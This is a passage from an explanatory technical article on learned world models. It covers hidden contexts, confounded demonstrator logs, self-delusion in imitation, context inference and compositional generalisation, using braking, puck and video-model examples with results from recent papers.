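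Random actions have to be safe enough to try, and someone has to decide on them before recording the data. A surgical robot might tolerate noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 but not 0.5, and by the linear calculation above, the smaller noise would require 2,500 times as many records for the same precision. Failed attempts and free exploration can also supply variation. OpenWAM's forward and inverse models could learn from such recordings on a real robot, because training them doesn't require the task to succeed, but Yu and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this.

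As another alternative to experiments, Yang Yu mentions using assumptions from outside the records. In the scalar example, one additional fact is enough. If an engineer knows from the physics that the state halves when nobody acts, the weight on z must be 0.5, and the records then determine that the weight on a is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This answer is only as reliable as the assumption, which can't be checked against the records.

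Old recordings sometimes contain the missing variation by accident. Suppose one operator always played a = z and another always played a = −z. The first operator's records give z′ = 0.9z and the second's give z′ = 0.1z. Neither set alone determines the mechanism, even with a longer recording or a better network, but pooling them leaves only one possible linear mechanism, with weights of 0.5 on z and 0.4 on a.

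That calculation assumes that both operators worked with the same mechanism. If the second operator's machine had weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the records would be the same, and the pooled model would be wrong for that machine. Yu shows with a separate construction that even having both actions in the data is not enough to determine what another action would do if the operators chose between them using information that the log leaves out.

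## When something unobserved differs between trajectories

A log can contain plenty of early and late braking and still have no column for the state of the road. The road surface is then a hidden context, meaning a variable that the model does not observe, that differs between trajectories and that changes the dynamics. Suppose each trajectory is a trip on a test track, where a car has to stop at a line several times. Half of the trips take place on ice and half on a dry road, and the surface stays the same throughout a trip. These are the chances of stopping before the line:

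| | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Brake early | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Brake late | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Early braking is better on both surfaces. Homogeneity across trajectories fails, because the same action at the same speed and distance has different results on different trips. Pooling the trips can still work if the driver chose when to brake using only information recorded in the log.

### One function of the whole history

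Suppose the driver cannot see the surface and decides when to brake from what has happened so far on the trip, perhaps with some randomness. Let c be the surface, h the history up to now, and p_c(o′ | h, a) the probability of the next observation o′ on surface c. If every trip draws its surface from the same distribution P(c), then

p(o′ | h, a) = Σ_c P(c | h) p_c(o′ | h, a)

Each surface counts in proportion to its probability given the history. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes the same kind of uncertainty about both the state and the environment in its definition of a world model.

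The right-hand side is one function for all trips only if P(c | h) does not depend on who was driving. To check this, write the probability that a trip has surface c and history h as a product:

P(c, h) = P(c) × L_c(h) × B(h)

Here L_c(h) is the probability of the observations in h on surface c, given the actions taken. B(h) is the product of the probabilities π(aₖ | hₖ) with which the driver chose those actions. Bayes' rule then gives

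P(c | h) = P(c) L_c(h) B(h) / Σ_c′ P(c′) L_c′(h) B(h) = P(c) L_c(h) / Σ_c′ P(c′) L_c′(h)

B(h) cancels because it is the same for every surface. After a given history, a driver who can't see the road is as likely to brake late on ice as on a dry road. The driver's next action therefore adds no information about the surface, so P(c | h, a) = P(c | h). A nervous driver who always brakes early after a slide will produce different histories from a bold one, but the probability of each surface given a particular history is the same whichever driver produced it.

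These are the correct predictions before the first stop and after each possible result:

| History so far | Probability of ice | Chance that early braking works next | Chance that late braking works next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Braked late, stopped | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Braked late, slid | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Braked early, stopped | 0.375 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Braked early, slid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

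A network that receives the history can learn this table from all the trips pooled together. It would also correct the rollouts of the box on an unknown floor, where the model in effect drew a new floor for every push. If the model samples 4 centimetres for the first push, that result enters the history, and the model predicts 4 centimetres for each of the other nine. Each rollout therefore totals 20 or 40 centimetres, as in reality. This works only if the model samples, because feeding back the average of 3 centimetres would create a history that neither floor could produce.

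The function depends on how common each surface is. In a month when nine trips in ten are icy, one successful late stop lowers the probability of ice to 0.5 instead of 0.1, although the physics is the same.

A model that receives only the current state is less protected, because the weights in its pooled average depend on the behaviour policy. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, describe an agent in a small grid world with a hidden wind. The agent drifts downwind as it moves, so its position becomes evidence about the wind.

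They calculated how much adding the wind as an input would improve the best state-based predictor, measured by the log probability of the next state. The gain was only 0.08 on 5,000 episodes of random moves, but 0.87 at positions spread evenly over the grid with all winds equally likely. When they moved the agent to a random place every two steps, the gain on the recorded moves rose to 0.72. A state-based model can therefore do well on the original episodes by using position as a substitute for wind. As Smirnov and colleagues point out, a different policy changes both the states that the agent visits and what can be inferred from them about the context.

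### Joining histories from two contexts

Splicing two episodes is safe if they share a mechanism and are in the same complete state where they join. On the test track, a dry trip and an icy trip can bring the car to the same speed at the same distance from the line and look identical in the log. Suppose a tester joins a dry trip with three successful late stops to the rest of an icy trip. Each success divides the odds of ice by 9, so three successes leave odds of 1 to 729, and the correct forecast is about a 0.90 chance that another late stop will succeed. But the spliced continuation comes from ice, where late braking works one time in ten, so the tester would mark a correct prediction as a mistake.

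Training on spliced trips would do more harm. If the past and the future come from separate trips chosen at random, the past contains no information about the surface in the future. The best prediction for late braking is then 0.50 after every history, so using histories no longer improves the prediction.

A spliced trip's history can also come from two surfaces. If three successful late stops from a dry trip are followed by three slides from an icy one, the odds of dry road versus ice return to 1 to 1, and the model predicts a 50% chance that late braking will succeed. That is right on average for real trips with the same record, but the spliced trip continues on ice, where the chance is 10%.

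Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, tested what happens when a world model receives records from the wrong context. They used a grid world in which hidden rules alter how each command moves the agent. The model receives 256 recorded transitions, each consisting of a picture, a command and the next picture, and then predicts the result of a separate command. A planner also used the predictions to steer the agent to a goal:

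| Records supplied | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Same rules, same layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Same rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Different rules, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Same rules, but commands shifted between records | 40.2% | 7.4% |

Records from another layout were almost as useful as records from the same layout when the rules matched, but records from the same layout under the wrong rules were worse than having no records. Splicing trajectories from different contexts gives the model records made under the wrong rules, with no sign that the rules have changed.

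### A driver who can see the ice

Now suppose the driver can see the surface, and brakes early at 90% of icy stops and 10% of dry ones. If someone restored the missing column, 1,000 first stops would look like this, apart from chance:

| | Ice | Dry road | Both, as logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early | 270 of 450 stopped | 50 of 50 stopped | 320 of 500, or 64% |
| Brake late | 5 of 50 stopped | 405 of 450 stopped | 410 of 500, or 82% |

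The log contains only the last column. Late braking is worse on each surface, but it looks better in that column because the driver mostly brakes late where stopping is easy. This is called confounding, which occurs when an unobserved variable influences both the recorded action and its outcome.

A planner that can't see the surface chooses without regard to it, so half of its stops will be on ice whichever action it picks. Causal notation writes do(a) for an action that someone imposes in this way:

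P(stop | do(early)) = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

P(stop | do(late)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

A planner that relied on the logged frequencies would brake late and succeed at half of the stops, while the driver succeeded at 73%. Copying the driver doesn't achieve that rate either. Yu points out that an imitator can match how often a demonstrator takes each action but lose the connection between the action and what the demonstrator saw. For example, an imitator that braked early at a random half of the stops would succeed at 65% of all stops.

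The error comes from the weights, P(c | h, a). The driver's policy now differs between surfaces, so it no longer cancels, and the weights no longer equal P(c | h). Of the 500 late stops in the log, 50 were on ice, so a model fitted to the log lowers the probability of ice from 0.5 to 0.1 when the action is late braking. This is correct for the driver's own stops, because the driver's late braking is evidence of a dry road. The planner's late braking gives no information about the road, so the probability should stay at 0.5, but the model still lowers it to 0.1.

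### The model's own actions as evidence

A longer history does not necessarily fix this. Suppose the driver chose afresh at every stop, with the same probabilities, and a history-based model fits the log perfectly. The planner then brakes late on ice and slides. The slide multiplies the odds of ice by 9, but the model also counts the late braking as evidence against ice and divides them by 9, so the odds are even again. For another late stop it predicts 0.82, as before, but the correct figure is 0.18. For early braking it still predicts 0.64. The planner therefore brakes late again, and would do so after any unbroken series of slides.

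Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion and credit earlier work with discovering it. They study sequence models, such as language models, that imitate an expert by sampling actions from their own predictions. In their smallest example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which, so every box opened in the records contains the prize. A model trained on those records picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

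The correction is to treat the model's own action as imposed. After action a and observation o, the two ways of updating are

Action as evidence: P(c | a, o) ∝ P(c) × π(a | c) × p_c(o | a)

Action as imposed: P(c | do(a), o) ∝ P(c) × p_c(o | a)

The second formula omits π(a | c), the expert's probability of choosing a in context c, so the imitator updates its belief about the context only from the result. Ortega and colleagues compared the two formulas in a game with five levers, where the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best lever 60% of the time. Over 20 rounds, two of the three imitators that used the first formula mostly repeated one wrong lever, while all three that used the second were mostly choosing the best lever by the end.

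The driver's knowledge of the surface affects a dynamics model fitted to a log, even though the model takes actions as inputs and never predicts them. The network learns how often each result followed each action in each context, and the driver's knowledge shaped those frequencies. If an engineer instead writes down the effect of each action in each context, the expert's policy never enters the calculation.

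Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from the problem of estimating effects from confounded records, because self-delusion can occur even when the whole causal model is known. In the braking log, both problems arise because the driver sees the ice. Ortega and colleagues describe training an agent to adapt correctly from recordings alone as an open problem. When the agent's action differs from the expert's, they reject continuing with another recording that begins with the agent's action, because that recording may come from a different context. They stress that this objection would hold even if the dataset contained every possible sequence.

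### What a confounded log leaves open

The driver's log contains 500 examples of each action, but Yu gives a minimal proof that such a log can still leave the effect of an action undetermined. A demonstrator sees a fair coin, which the log omits, and takes action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. In one environment, the result equals the action, while in another, the result equals the coin and the action has no effect. Both produce the same log, in which half the records show action 1 with result 1 and half show action 0 with result 0. If someone else imposes action 1, the result is always 1 in the first environment but only half the time in the second.

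The braking log limits the possible success rates of early and late braking, but not enough to rank the two actions. Early braking worked at 320 of the 1,000 stops. Its outcome is unknown at the 500 stops where the driver braked late, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 82%. The range for late braking is likewise 41% to 91%. The true rates, 80% for early braking and 50% for late braking, lie within these ranges, but so do rates that would make late braking the better action.

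Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that, even with unlimited records of this kind, the best predictor's expected squared error when someone imposes the action is at least the square of the gap between its prediction and the true average. For late braking the gap is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, which adds about 0.10 to the squared error. In a system of connected parts, this bias can grow, shrink or cancel as it passes from one part to the next.

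Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, list four conditions under which the logged frequencies do give the effect of an imposed action:

- Consistency: braking late on a planner's instruction has the same result as the driver's late braking would have had at that stop.
- Positivity: after every history that the planner considers, the demonstrator had some chance of taking the action.
- Modularity: imposing the action changes only how the action is chosen, and everything else works as before.
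- No hidden action confounding: once the history is known, the demonstrator's choice of action gives no further information about what each action would lead to.

If all four hold, p(s′ | h, a) = p(s′ | h, do(a)). The proof relies on the action adding no information about the hidden variable once the history is known, as in the calculation for the driver who couldn't see the road. The model doesn't have to observe that variable. According to Yang and colleagues, partial observability creates uncertainty, but it creates confounding only if unrecorded information also enters the behaviour policy. Their remedies include randomising actions and recording what the demonstrator saw.

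Even then, the log gives only averages. On ice, early braking works at 60% of stops and late braking at 10%, so at somewhere between 50% and 60% of stops, the car would stop if it braked early but slide if it braked late. No log can narrow that range, because the car never brakes both early and late at the same stop.

### Models that infer the context

When the conditions hold, a network still has to learn to extract the context from the history. In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one network compresses recent transitions into a short vector, which a second network uses to predict the next state and a third uses to predict the previous state. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also infers a context from a fixed number of recent observations and actions, and supplies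 it to a world model and a policy.

A few recent images are often not enough to predict what happens next. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiCalWorld*, give the example of an opaque bottle, which looks the same full or empty but responds differently to a push. In their method, the agent first explores the scene, and a network compresses a clip of that exploration into one vector that informs all later predictions. The network needs no labels for weight or friction. For each training transition, it receives a clip from another recording of the same physical setup, so someone has to know which recordings share a setup or sort them by the clustering methods described earlier.

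Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, keep a memory of every transition that the agent has carried out in its current world, including those from earlier episodes. A network summarises the memory before each plan, and no weights change. They trained versions of LeWorldModel on worlds that differed in friction, damping, motor strength and other respects. Then they measured how often the planner succeeded at Push-T in new worlds:

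| | Changes within the training range | Changes beyond it | Kinds of change absent from training | Several changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without memory | 56.3% | 50.3% | 66.5% | 32.0% |
| Memory cleared after each episode | 67.9% | 59.8% | 75.2% | 42.0% |
| Memory kept across episodes | 86.3% | 72.3% | 84.5% | 53.2% |
| Memory from another world | 58.1% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 19.8% |

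Earlier episodes helped in all four groups. Memory from another world was very harmful when several things had changed at once. In other cases it sometimes helped a little, usually when that world differed from the standard one in a similar way to the test world. Training also used privileged information, the true physical parameters of the training worlds, to guide the summary. Without that guidance, success was 3.7 to 6.5 points lower, but still well above the version without memory. The benefit was much smaller on real robot recordings, where memory from the same scene reduced prediction error by 1.3% on average.

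Yan and colleagues trained a model on single rules in a grid world, then tested it on pairs of rules it had never seen together. With 256 transitions as context, its accuracy rose from 31.6% to 69.3%. Larger training budgets generally increased the benefit of context for prediction, but not always for planning. Context raised the share of goals reached by as much as 45.9 points, but by only 26.6 at the largest budget. Yan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to overfitting, since the error on unseen pairs rose while the training error kept falling.

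Xiong, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *MrCoM*, pool data from three simulated robots with different bodies. Their theory assumes that if observations from two robots map to the same latent state, the same action has the same transition probabilities for both. This is the homogeneity assumption again, applied to a learned state. They trained on bodies within 10% of the standard size, then tested on bodies within 20% and a wider range of target speeds. For the hopping robot, the 2020 context-aware model scored 42.1 on the training range and 21.2 on the wider one, while their own model scored 52.1 and 48.1. The scores varied a lot between runs, and the change in target speeds makes it hard to say how much of the drop came from the dynamics.

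In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million trajectories from 80 environments. This reduced prediction errors in three new environments, including for actions unlike those in the data. But before testing the model, they trained it further on recordings from the new environments, so the result doesn't show what the model could infer from context alone.

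### When inference fails

No method can identify the surface before the first stop, and some actions reveal more than others. A successful late stop divides the odds of ice by 9, while a successful early stop divides them by only about 1.7. A cautious planner would therefore need about four early stops to learn as much as from one late stop. Similarly, Luo and colleagues warn that a clip without contact or motion cannot reveal the physics of a scene. Yan and colleagues found that 256 copies of one transition raised accuracy only from 31.8% to 36.8%.

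A little varied experience can be enough for a model to adapt to an unobserved difference. Pinon and colleagues measured the error in predicting a pushed block's final position in four worlds with altered commands or push strength. The typical error was 31 pixels with an empty memory, 12 after one episode and 10 after 150. They assume that the dynamics stay fixed while the memory grows. When they changed the world every 25 episodes and kept only the last 50 transitions, the model took about ten episodes to adapt.

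Contexts outside the training range are harder. Suppose the car reaches a surface where early braking works only 20% of the time. A model with only two contexts, ice and dry road, will classify the surface as ice and never predict less than a 60% chance that early braking works, however many slides occur. A neural network can do better by extrapolating. In Pinon and colleagues' model, the summary vector kept changing in a consistent direction as friction moved past the training range.

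Even so, extrapolation is unreliable. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm task, the success rate was 80.5% within the training range and 28.9% beyond it. When Pinon and colleagues added the same kind of memory to a different base model, the rates were 87.2% and 62.3%. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) distinguishes recognising a familiar environment from learning a new one. If a model has learned only to recognise ice and dry road, neither option is correct on a third surface.

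Confounded demonstrators are a separate problem that experiments with random actions do not test. Yan and colleagues collected both their context and their training transitions with random actions, so the actions contained no information about the hidden rules. But a context network trained on trips by the driver who sees the ice can lower its loss by inferring the surface from when the driver braked. A camera that showed the ice would remove the problem, because the surface would then be part of the history. Without the camera, testing the model on more of the driver's trips would not reveal the error, because late braking on those trips does indicate a dry road.

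## Familiar states and actions in new combinations

A model can also fail on a recombined rollout when nothing is hidden, the physics never changes and every part of the situation is familiar. *AnyGoal* isolates this case by taking world models trained on recordings of one task and giving them new goals in the same simulator. These goals require positions and movements that all occur in the training data, but rarely together.

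### Eight new goals with the same physics

There are four base tasks. Two are Push-T and Cube, the earlier task in which a robot arm moves a cube. In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a gap between two rooms, and in Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot. Each base task has one variant in free space, and all but TwoRoom have one or two that require contact:

| Base task | Free space | Contact |
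|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | TR-Route: follow a bent path | none |
| Push-T | Avoid-T: reach a corner region without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block over the target, turned the opposite way. Antigoal: push the block away from the target |
| Insert-Peg | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the target box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
| Cube | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without handling the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces |

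In the Push-T recordings, the expert nearly always moves towards the block when the agent is far from it. Avoid-T requires the same positions and the same kinds of movement, but often in other directions, so the combinations are new.

*AnyGoal* separately checks each factor, which is one part of the state or action, such as the block's position or angle. At least 99% of a factor's values in the variant must lie between the lowest and highest values in the base recordings. Angles that wrap around skip this range test. There are also two stricter tests. One rejects values further from the average than 99% of the recorded values, and the other rejects values in a sparser region than 99% of the recorded values. At least 95% of the variant's values must pass each of these two tests. Every factor passed in all eight variants.

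Another test combines the state and action into one vector and estimates what share of the variant's vectors fall in regions that are reasonably common in the base recordings. A low share means that the combinations are rare even though their parts are not. The test is more convincing for Push-T, where the vector has 7 dimensions, than for Insert-Peg, where it has 33, because density estimates become unreliable with so many dimensions.

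Five of the models work from images. LeWorldModel is the design described earlier. Sensorimotor World Model is similar, but it is also trained so that an action can be identified from the latent states before and after it. DINO-WM uses an image encoder pretrained on other images. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three more models receive the true state from the simulator, so their errors can't come from misreading an image.

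All the models were trained only on the base tasks and evaluated on rollout error and planning success. Rollout error is the mean squared error after 5 or 25 environment steps. It is comparable only within one model, because some models predict latent states and others predict pictures or positions. Planning success is measured with the same cross-entropy planner for every model. The agent starts from a state in a recording of the variant and has 50 steps to reach the state recorded 25 steps later. In the Push-T family, success requires a combined position error below 20 pixels for the agent and block, and a block angle within 20 degrees of the goal.

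### Planning and prediction under the new goals

These are the planning success rates, in per cent. The last column gives the range for the three models with the true state:

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 99–100 |
| TR-Route (free) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| Push-T | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 89–93 |
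| Avoid-T (free) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 99–100 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 54–71 |
| Antigoal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 76–81 |
| Insert-Peg | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 71–74 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 81–92 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17–25 |
| Cube | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 21–30 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 58–95 |
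| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 11–19 |

With the true state, all three models did at least as well in every free-space variant as on the base task, and worse in every contact variant. Their rollout errors followed a similar pattern. Multiplying the error ratios in *AnyGoal* by the base errors gives these figures for five steps:

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
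| LeWorldModel | 0.0074 | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| Sensorimotor | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| DriftWorld | 0.0013 | 0.0009 | 0.0034 |
| Transformer with the true state | 0.000005 | 0.000006 | 0.0024 |

The transformer's squared error barely changed on Avoid-T but grew about 476-fold on Stack-T. The ratio is large partly because the base error is tiny. In the model's own units, the typical error rose from about 0.002 to 0.05. Across the four contact variants, squared error grew between 13-fold and about 1,000-fold for two of the three models with the true state. The third, a small generative model, had smaller increases, and its error fell on Cube-Diagonal, where its base error was already large.

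Planning success may have dropped partly because the tasks are harder, and not only because the predictions are worse. Running the planner with a perfect simulator would separate the two causes, but the comparison doesn't include that test. The rollout errors are therefore better evidence that the learned dynamics fail at contact.

Most image-based models also failed in free space. On Avoid-T, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM's from 74% to 11%. *AnyGoal* attributes such failures partly to the encoder. Familiar agent and block positions can combine into an image unlike any in training, which the encoder may then misread. Sensorimotor World Model, however, kept its success rate in all four free-space variants. Its training objective may have helped it keep track of what the agent controls, but it also used one past image where the other models used three, so the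 comparison doesn't identify the cause.

In TwoRoom, DriftWorld's squared error on TR-Route fell to about 1% of its base value, yet its planning success fell from 90% to 73%. IRASim also predicted slightly better and planned worse. Encoder errors on unfamiliar images can't explain these drops, because only the agent's position changes and every position on the new route is familiar. A planner chooses the candidate that ends closest to the goal by the model's own measure of distance. If that measure distorts real distances, accurate predictions can still lead to a bad choice.

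The opposite happened on Cube-Hop. The transformer with the true state had 14 times its base error over five steps, but it planned successfully in 95% of trials, compared with 30% on the base task. In free space, many paths lead to the goal, so a planner can tolerate some error. With contact, fewer action sequences work, and model error and planning success agreed more closely.

### How strongly a model responds to its action

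One possible reason for the failure on Avoid-T is that the model has learned what the expert usually does in each state and gives too little weight to the action it receives. To look for this, *AnyGoal* holds a recorded state fixed, replaces the recorded action a with each of n alternatives a′, and measures how far the model's internal numbers φ move:

S(s) = (1/n) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

This is the model's action sensitivity in state s. For Push-T, the nine alternatives are staying still and moving in eight directions, all within the range of recorded actions.

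Sensitivity was lower where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. In Push-T, this was far from the block, where the expert heads straight for it. In TwoRoom, it was where experts head for the gap, and in Insert-Peg, where the arm carries the peg to the slot. In Cube, it was close to the table, where most movements are vertical. One would expect this pattern if the model predicted partly from the expert's habits, which the training loss allows when the records don't determine what other actions would do.

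A correct model can have low sensitivity to the action. If the agent is pressed against a wall, several different pushes don't move it, and the model should predict the same result for all of them. The internal numbers also have no natural scale, so a small change in them may still produce the right change in the prediction. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a model is correct. In the earlier example with a single state z and action a, the true mechanism was 0.5z + 0.4a and one wrong model was 1.3z − 0.4a, so changing the action moves both predictions equally far but in opposite directions.

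The models with the true state learned from the same kind of Push-T recordings and still succeeded in at least 99% of Avoid-T trials, which also counts against a simple version of this explanation. The recordings therefore contained enough variation for some networks to learn how the agent moves in free space. LeWorldModel may have relied on the expert's habits, misread the images or both, and the sensitivity scores can't show which.

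### When a new combination needs no new evidence

The difference between free space and contact comes from what determines the agent's next position. In free space, that position depends on the agent's current position and its move, but not on where the block is, so a new pairing of agent and block positions is irrelevant to predicting it. During a push, the agent's next position also depends on the block's position and angle.

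An appendix to *AnyGoal* turns this into a proposition. Let z_k be one part of the state, and let u_k be the parts of the current state and action that affect it. A regime r is a type of interaction, such as free motion, contact or grasping. Within a regime, each part of the next state has its own local mechanism:

z_k′ = T_{k,r}(u_k)

The proposition assumes four things:

1. The state contains everything relevant, and the transition mechanism is the same for the old and new goals.
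2. The model has learned each local mechanism, with an error of at most ε_{k,r} for any input that occurred in training, and it can tell which regime applies.
3. Each u_k contains only a few of the numbers that make up the state and action.
4. Every value of u_k that comes up under the new goal also occurred in training, in the same regime.

The error in the whole predicted next state is then at most √(Σ_k ε_{k,r}²), even if the full combination is new. This holds because each local prediction uses a familiar input, so its error is at most ε_{k,r}, and the squared errors of the parts add up.

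Suppose two pucks slide along a frictionless track. Puck B is three times as heavy as puck A, and both are small enough to treat as points. Positions are in centimetres and speeds in centimetres per step:

| Episode | A now | A next | B now | B next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at 10, speed 4 | at 14 | at 80, speed −1 | at 79 |
| 2 | at 30, speed 4 | at 34 | at 60, at rest | at 60 |
| 3 | at 5, speed 1 | at 6 | at 32, at rest | at 32 |

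No episode pairs A from episode 1 with B from episode 2, but each puck moves as it did in its original episode, so the answer is 14 and 60. If the model's error is at most 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, its total Euclidean error is at most 0.5.

This can greatly reduce the number of recordings needed. If position and speed can each take ten values, each puck has 100 possible states, and the two pucks together have 10,000 combinations. A hundred well-chosen recordings could cover every state of each puck.

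The next combination pairs A from episode 2 with B from episode 3. Predicting each puck separately puts A at 34 and B at 32, as if A had passed through B. A actually reaches B after half a step. If the collision loses no energy, A bounces back at speed 2 and ends at 31, while B moves off at speed 2 and ends at 33. A's next position now depends on B's position and speed, so condition 4 requires earlier collisions with a similar gap and similar speeds.

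Part of the difficulty lies in meeting the second condition. A model has to compare both pucks' positions and speeds to decide whether they will collide, so even the choice to treat them separately depends on the combination. If no training episode contains a collision, nothing in the data shows that one puck can't pass through another. The proposition also covers only one step, and its ε is the largest error at any familiar input, whereas training usually reduces the average error.

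The factor checks in *AnyGoal* measure the gripper's angle and the cube's orientation separately, but the outcome of a grasp depends on the angle between them. That relative angle is new in Cube-Diagonal, so the variant violates condition 4 despite passing every check. Even an ideal learner might fail there without further knowledge of physics. The contact failure still matters for planning with the model, but it doesn't show that the model did not learn something its data was enough to determine.

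### Making new transitions from old ones

The same idea was behind an earlier method for enlarging a dataset. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, give the example of a billiard table. Over a whole game any ball can hit any other, so a fixed list of what affects each ball would have to include all of them. At most moments, though, few balls are touching. The method exploits those moments:

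1. Take two recorded transitions.
2. For each of them, work out which parts of the next state depend on which parts of the current state and action. Parts without any link between them form independent components.
3. Choose a component that is independent in both transitions, such as one ball, and copy its current state, action and next state from the second transition into the first.
4. Repeat the dependence check on the result, and keep it only if the copied component is still independent.

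Step 3 rules out a ball that was colliding in its own recording, and step 4 a swap that would put two balls on a collision course, like the pucks at 30 and 32.

Swapping components among n transitions, each with m independent components, gives up to n^m combinations. A thousand transitions with three components could give a billion. These combinations still contain only a thousand records of each component, so swapping teaches a network which components don't affect each other but adds no information about how any one of them moves.

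In a footnote, Pitis and colleagues describe a case where swapping fails. One of two rooms has an icy floor. Within each room, the floor is constant, so it seems to have no effect on how anyone moves. But copying a movement from the icy room into the other one produces a false transition. Pitis and colleagues therefore require each component to follow the same equations in both source transitions and in the new one, which is the shared-mechanism assumption applied to one component at a time.

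They tested the method on a version of Pong with three components, the ball and two paddles. The agent learned from a fixed set of transitions, either alone or with an equal number of artificial ones. The table shows its success rate in per cent:

| Real transitions | Real only | With a learned model's predictions | With swapped components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 |
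| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 |

Swapping helped about as much as doubling the real data. A learned network checked for dependence. The same network had been a poor dynamics model for this game, so it seems easier to learn whether two things interact than to predict what happens when they do. In two tasks where a robot moves pucks or blocks, a hand-written rule that treated objects more than 10 centimetres apart as independent was enough. The agents in these experiments learned policies directly, so the results don't show how much swapping would improve a world model.

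Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to the dynamics model. They predict each state variable only from the variables that affect it, called its causal parents. Their simplest example has three variables, each an integer from −10 to 10, and the next value of each depends only on its own current value. An ordinary transition table has 9,261 states to fill. A model that uses only the parents needs 21 values for each variable. It can pool all the records in which that variable has the same value, whatever the values of the other two, so it can make predictions for states that never occurred.

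A learner must first identify each variable's parents, the inputs that determine its next value. Tomar and colleagues compare data from several policies and look for inputs whose relation to the next value stays the same under all of them. Their approach also treats the parents as fixed, so it would help little on a billiard table, where every ball is occasionally a parent of every other. The proposition in *AnyGoal* allows parents to change by adding regimes, but leaves open how a network should discover them.

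### Video models and simple physics

Video models show the same problem at a larger scale. In an early test, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated shapes that moved, fell and collided. These models receive no actions and continue a video from its first one or three frames.

A model with 310 million parameters trained on three million videos had a velocity error of 0.012 for a ball moving at a constant speed within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. For speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427, and larger models and more data didn't reliably reduce it. The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. For instance, a model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse.

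After training on videos of a ball and a square in which only one of them moved, the model correctly predicted both moving at once. This case is easy because the objects don't touch. The same kind of model failed on new combinations of colour and shape. When all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, a blue ball turned into a square as soon as the model started predicting, in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Nothing in the training videos showed that colour and shape could vary separately.

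In a harder experiment, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets. Kang and colleagues kept ten sets for testing and asked people to judge whether the generated videos were physically plausible:

| Sets in training | Implausible, familiar sets | Implausible, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six sets already included every pairing of the eight kinds of object, but this was evidently not enough, perhaps because a pair can meet at many angles and speeds, or because three objects can interact at once. The larger collections also contained more videos, 6 million compared with 600,000, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

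Building more structure into a model can reduce the amount of training data it needs. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested a program-based predictor on the same constant-speed task. After training on 10 or 100 videos, the predictor was more accurate outside the training range than video generators trained on up to three million.

Newer video models have also done better than the 2024 results might suggest. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six generators already trained on general video and adapted them to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each lamp video used for training contained one hanging object. When a test scene had two or three, all six models kept every object, and each object swung with its own period. Two models trained from scratch on the same lamp videos fitted them with about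 half the error of the best adapted model, but merged three objects into one. Training on general video evidently helped the adapted models handle scenes with several objects.

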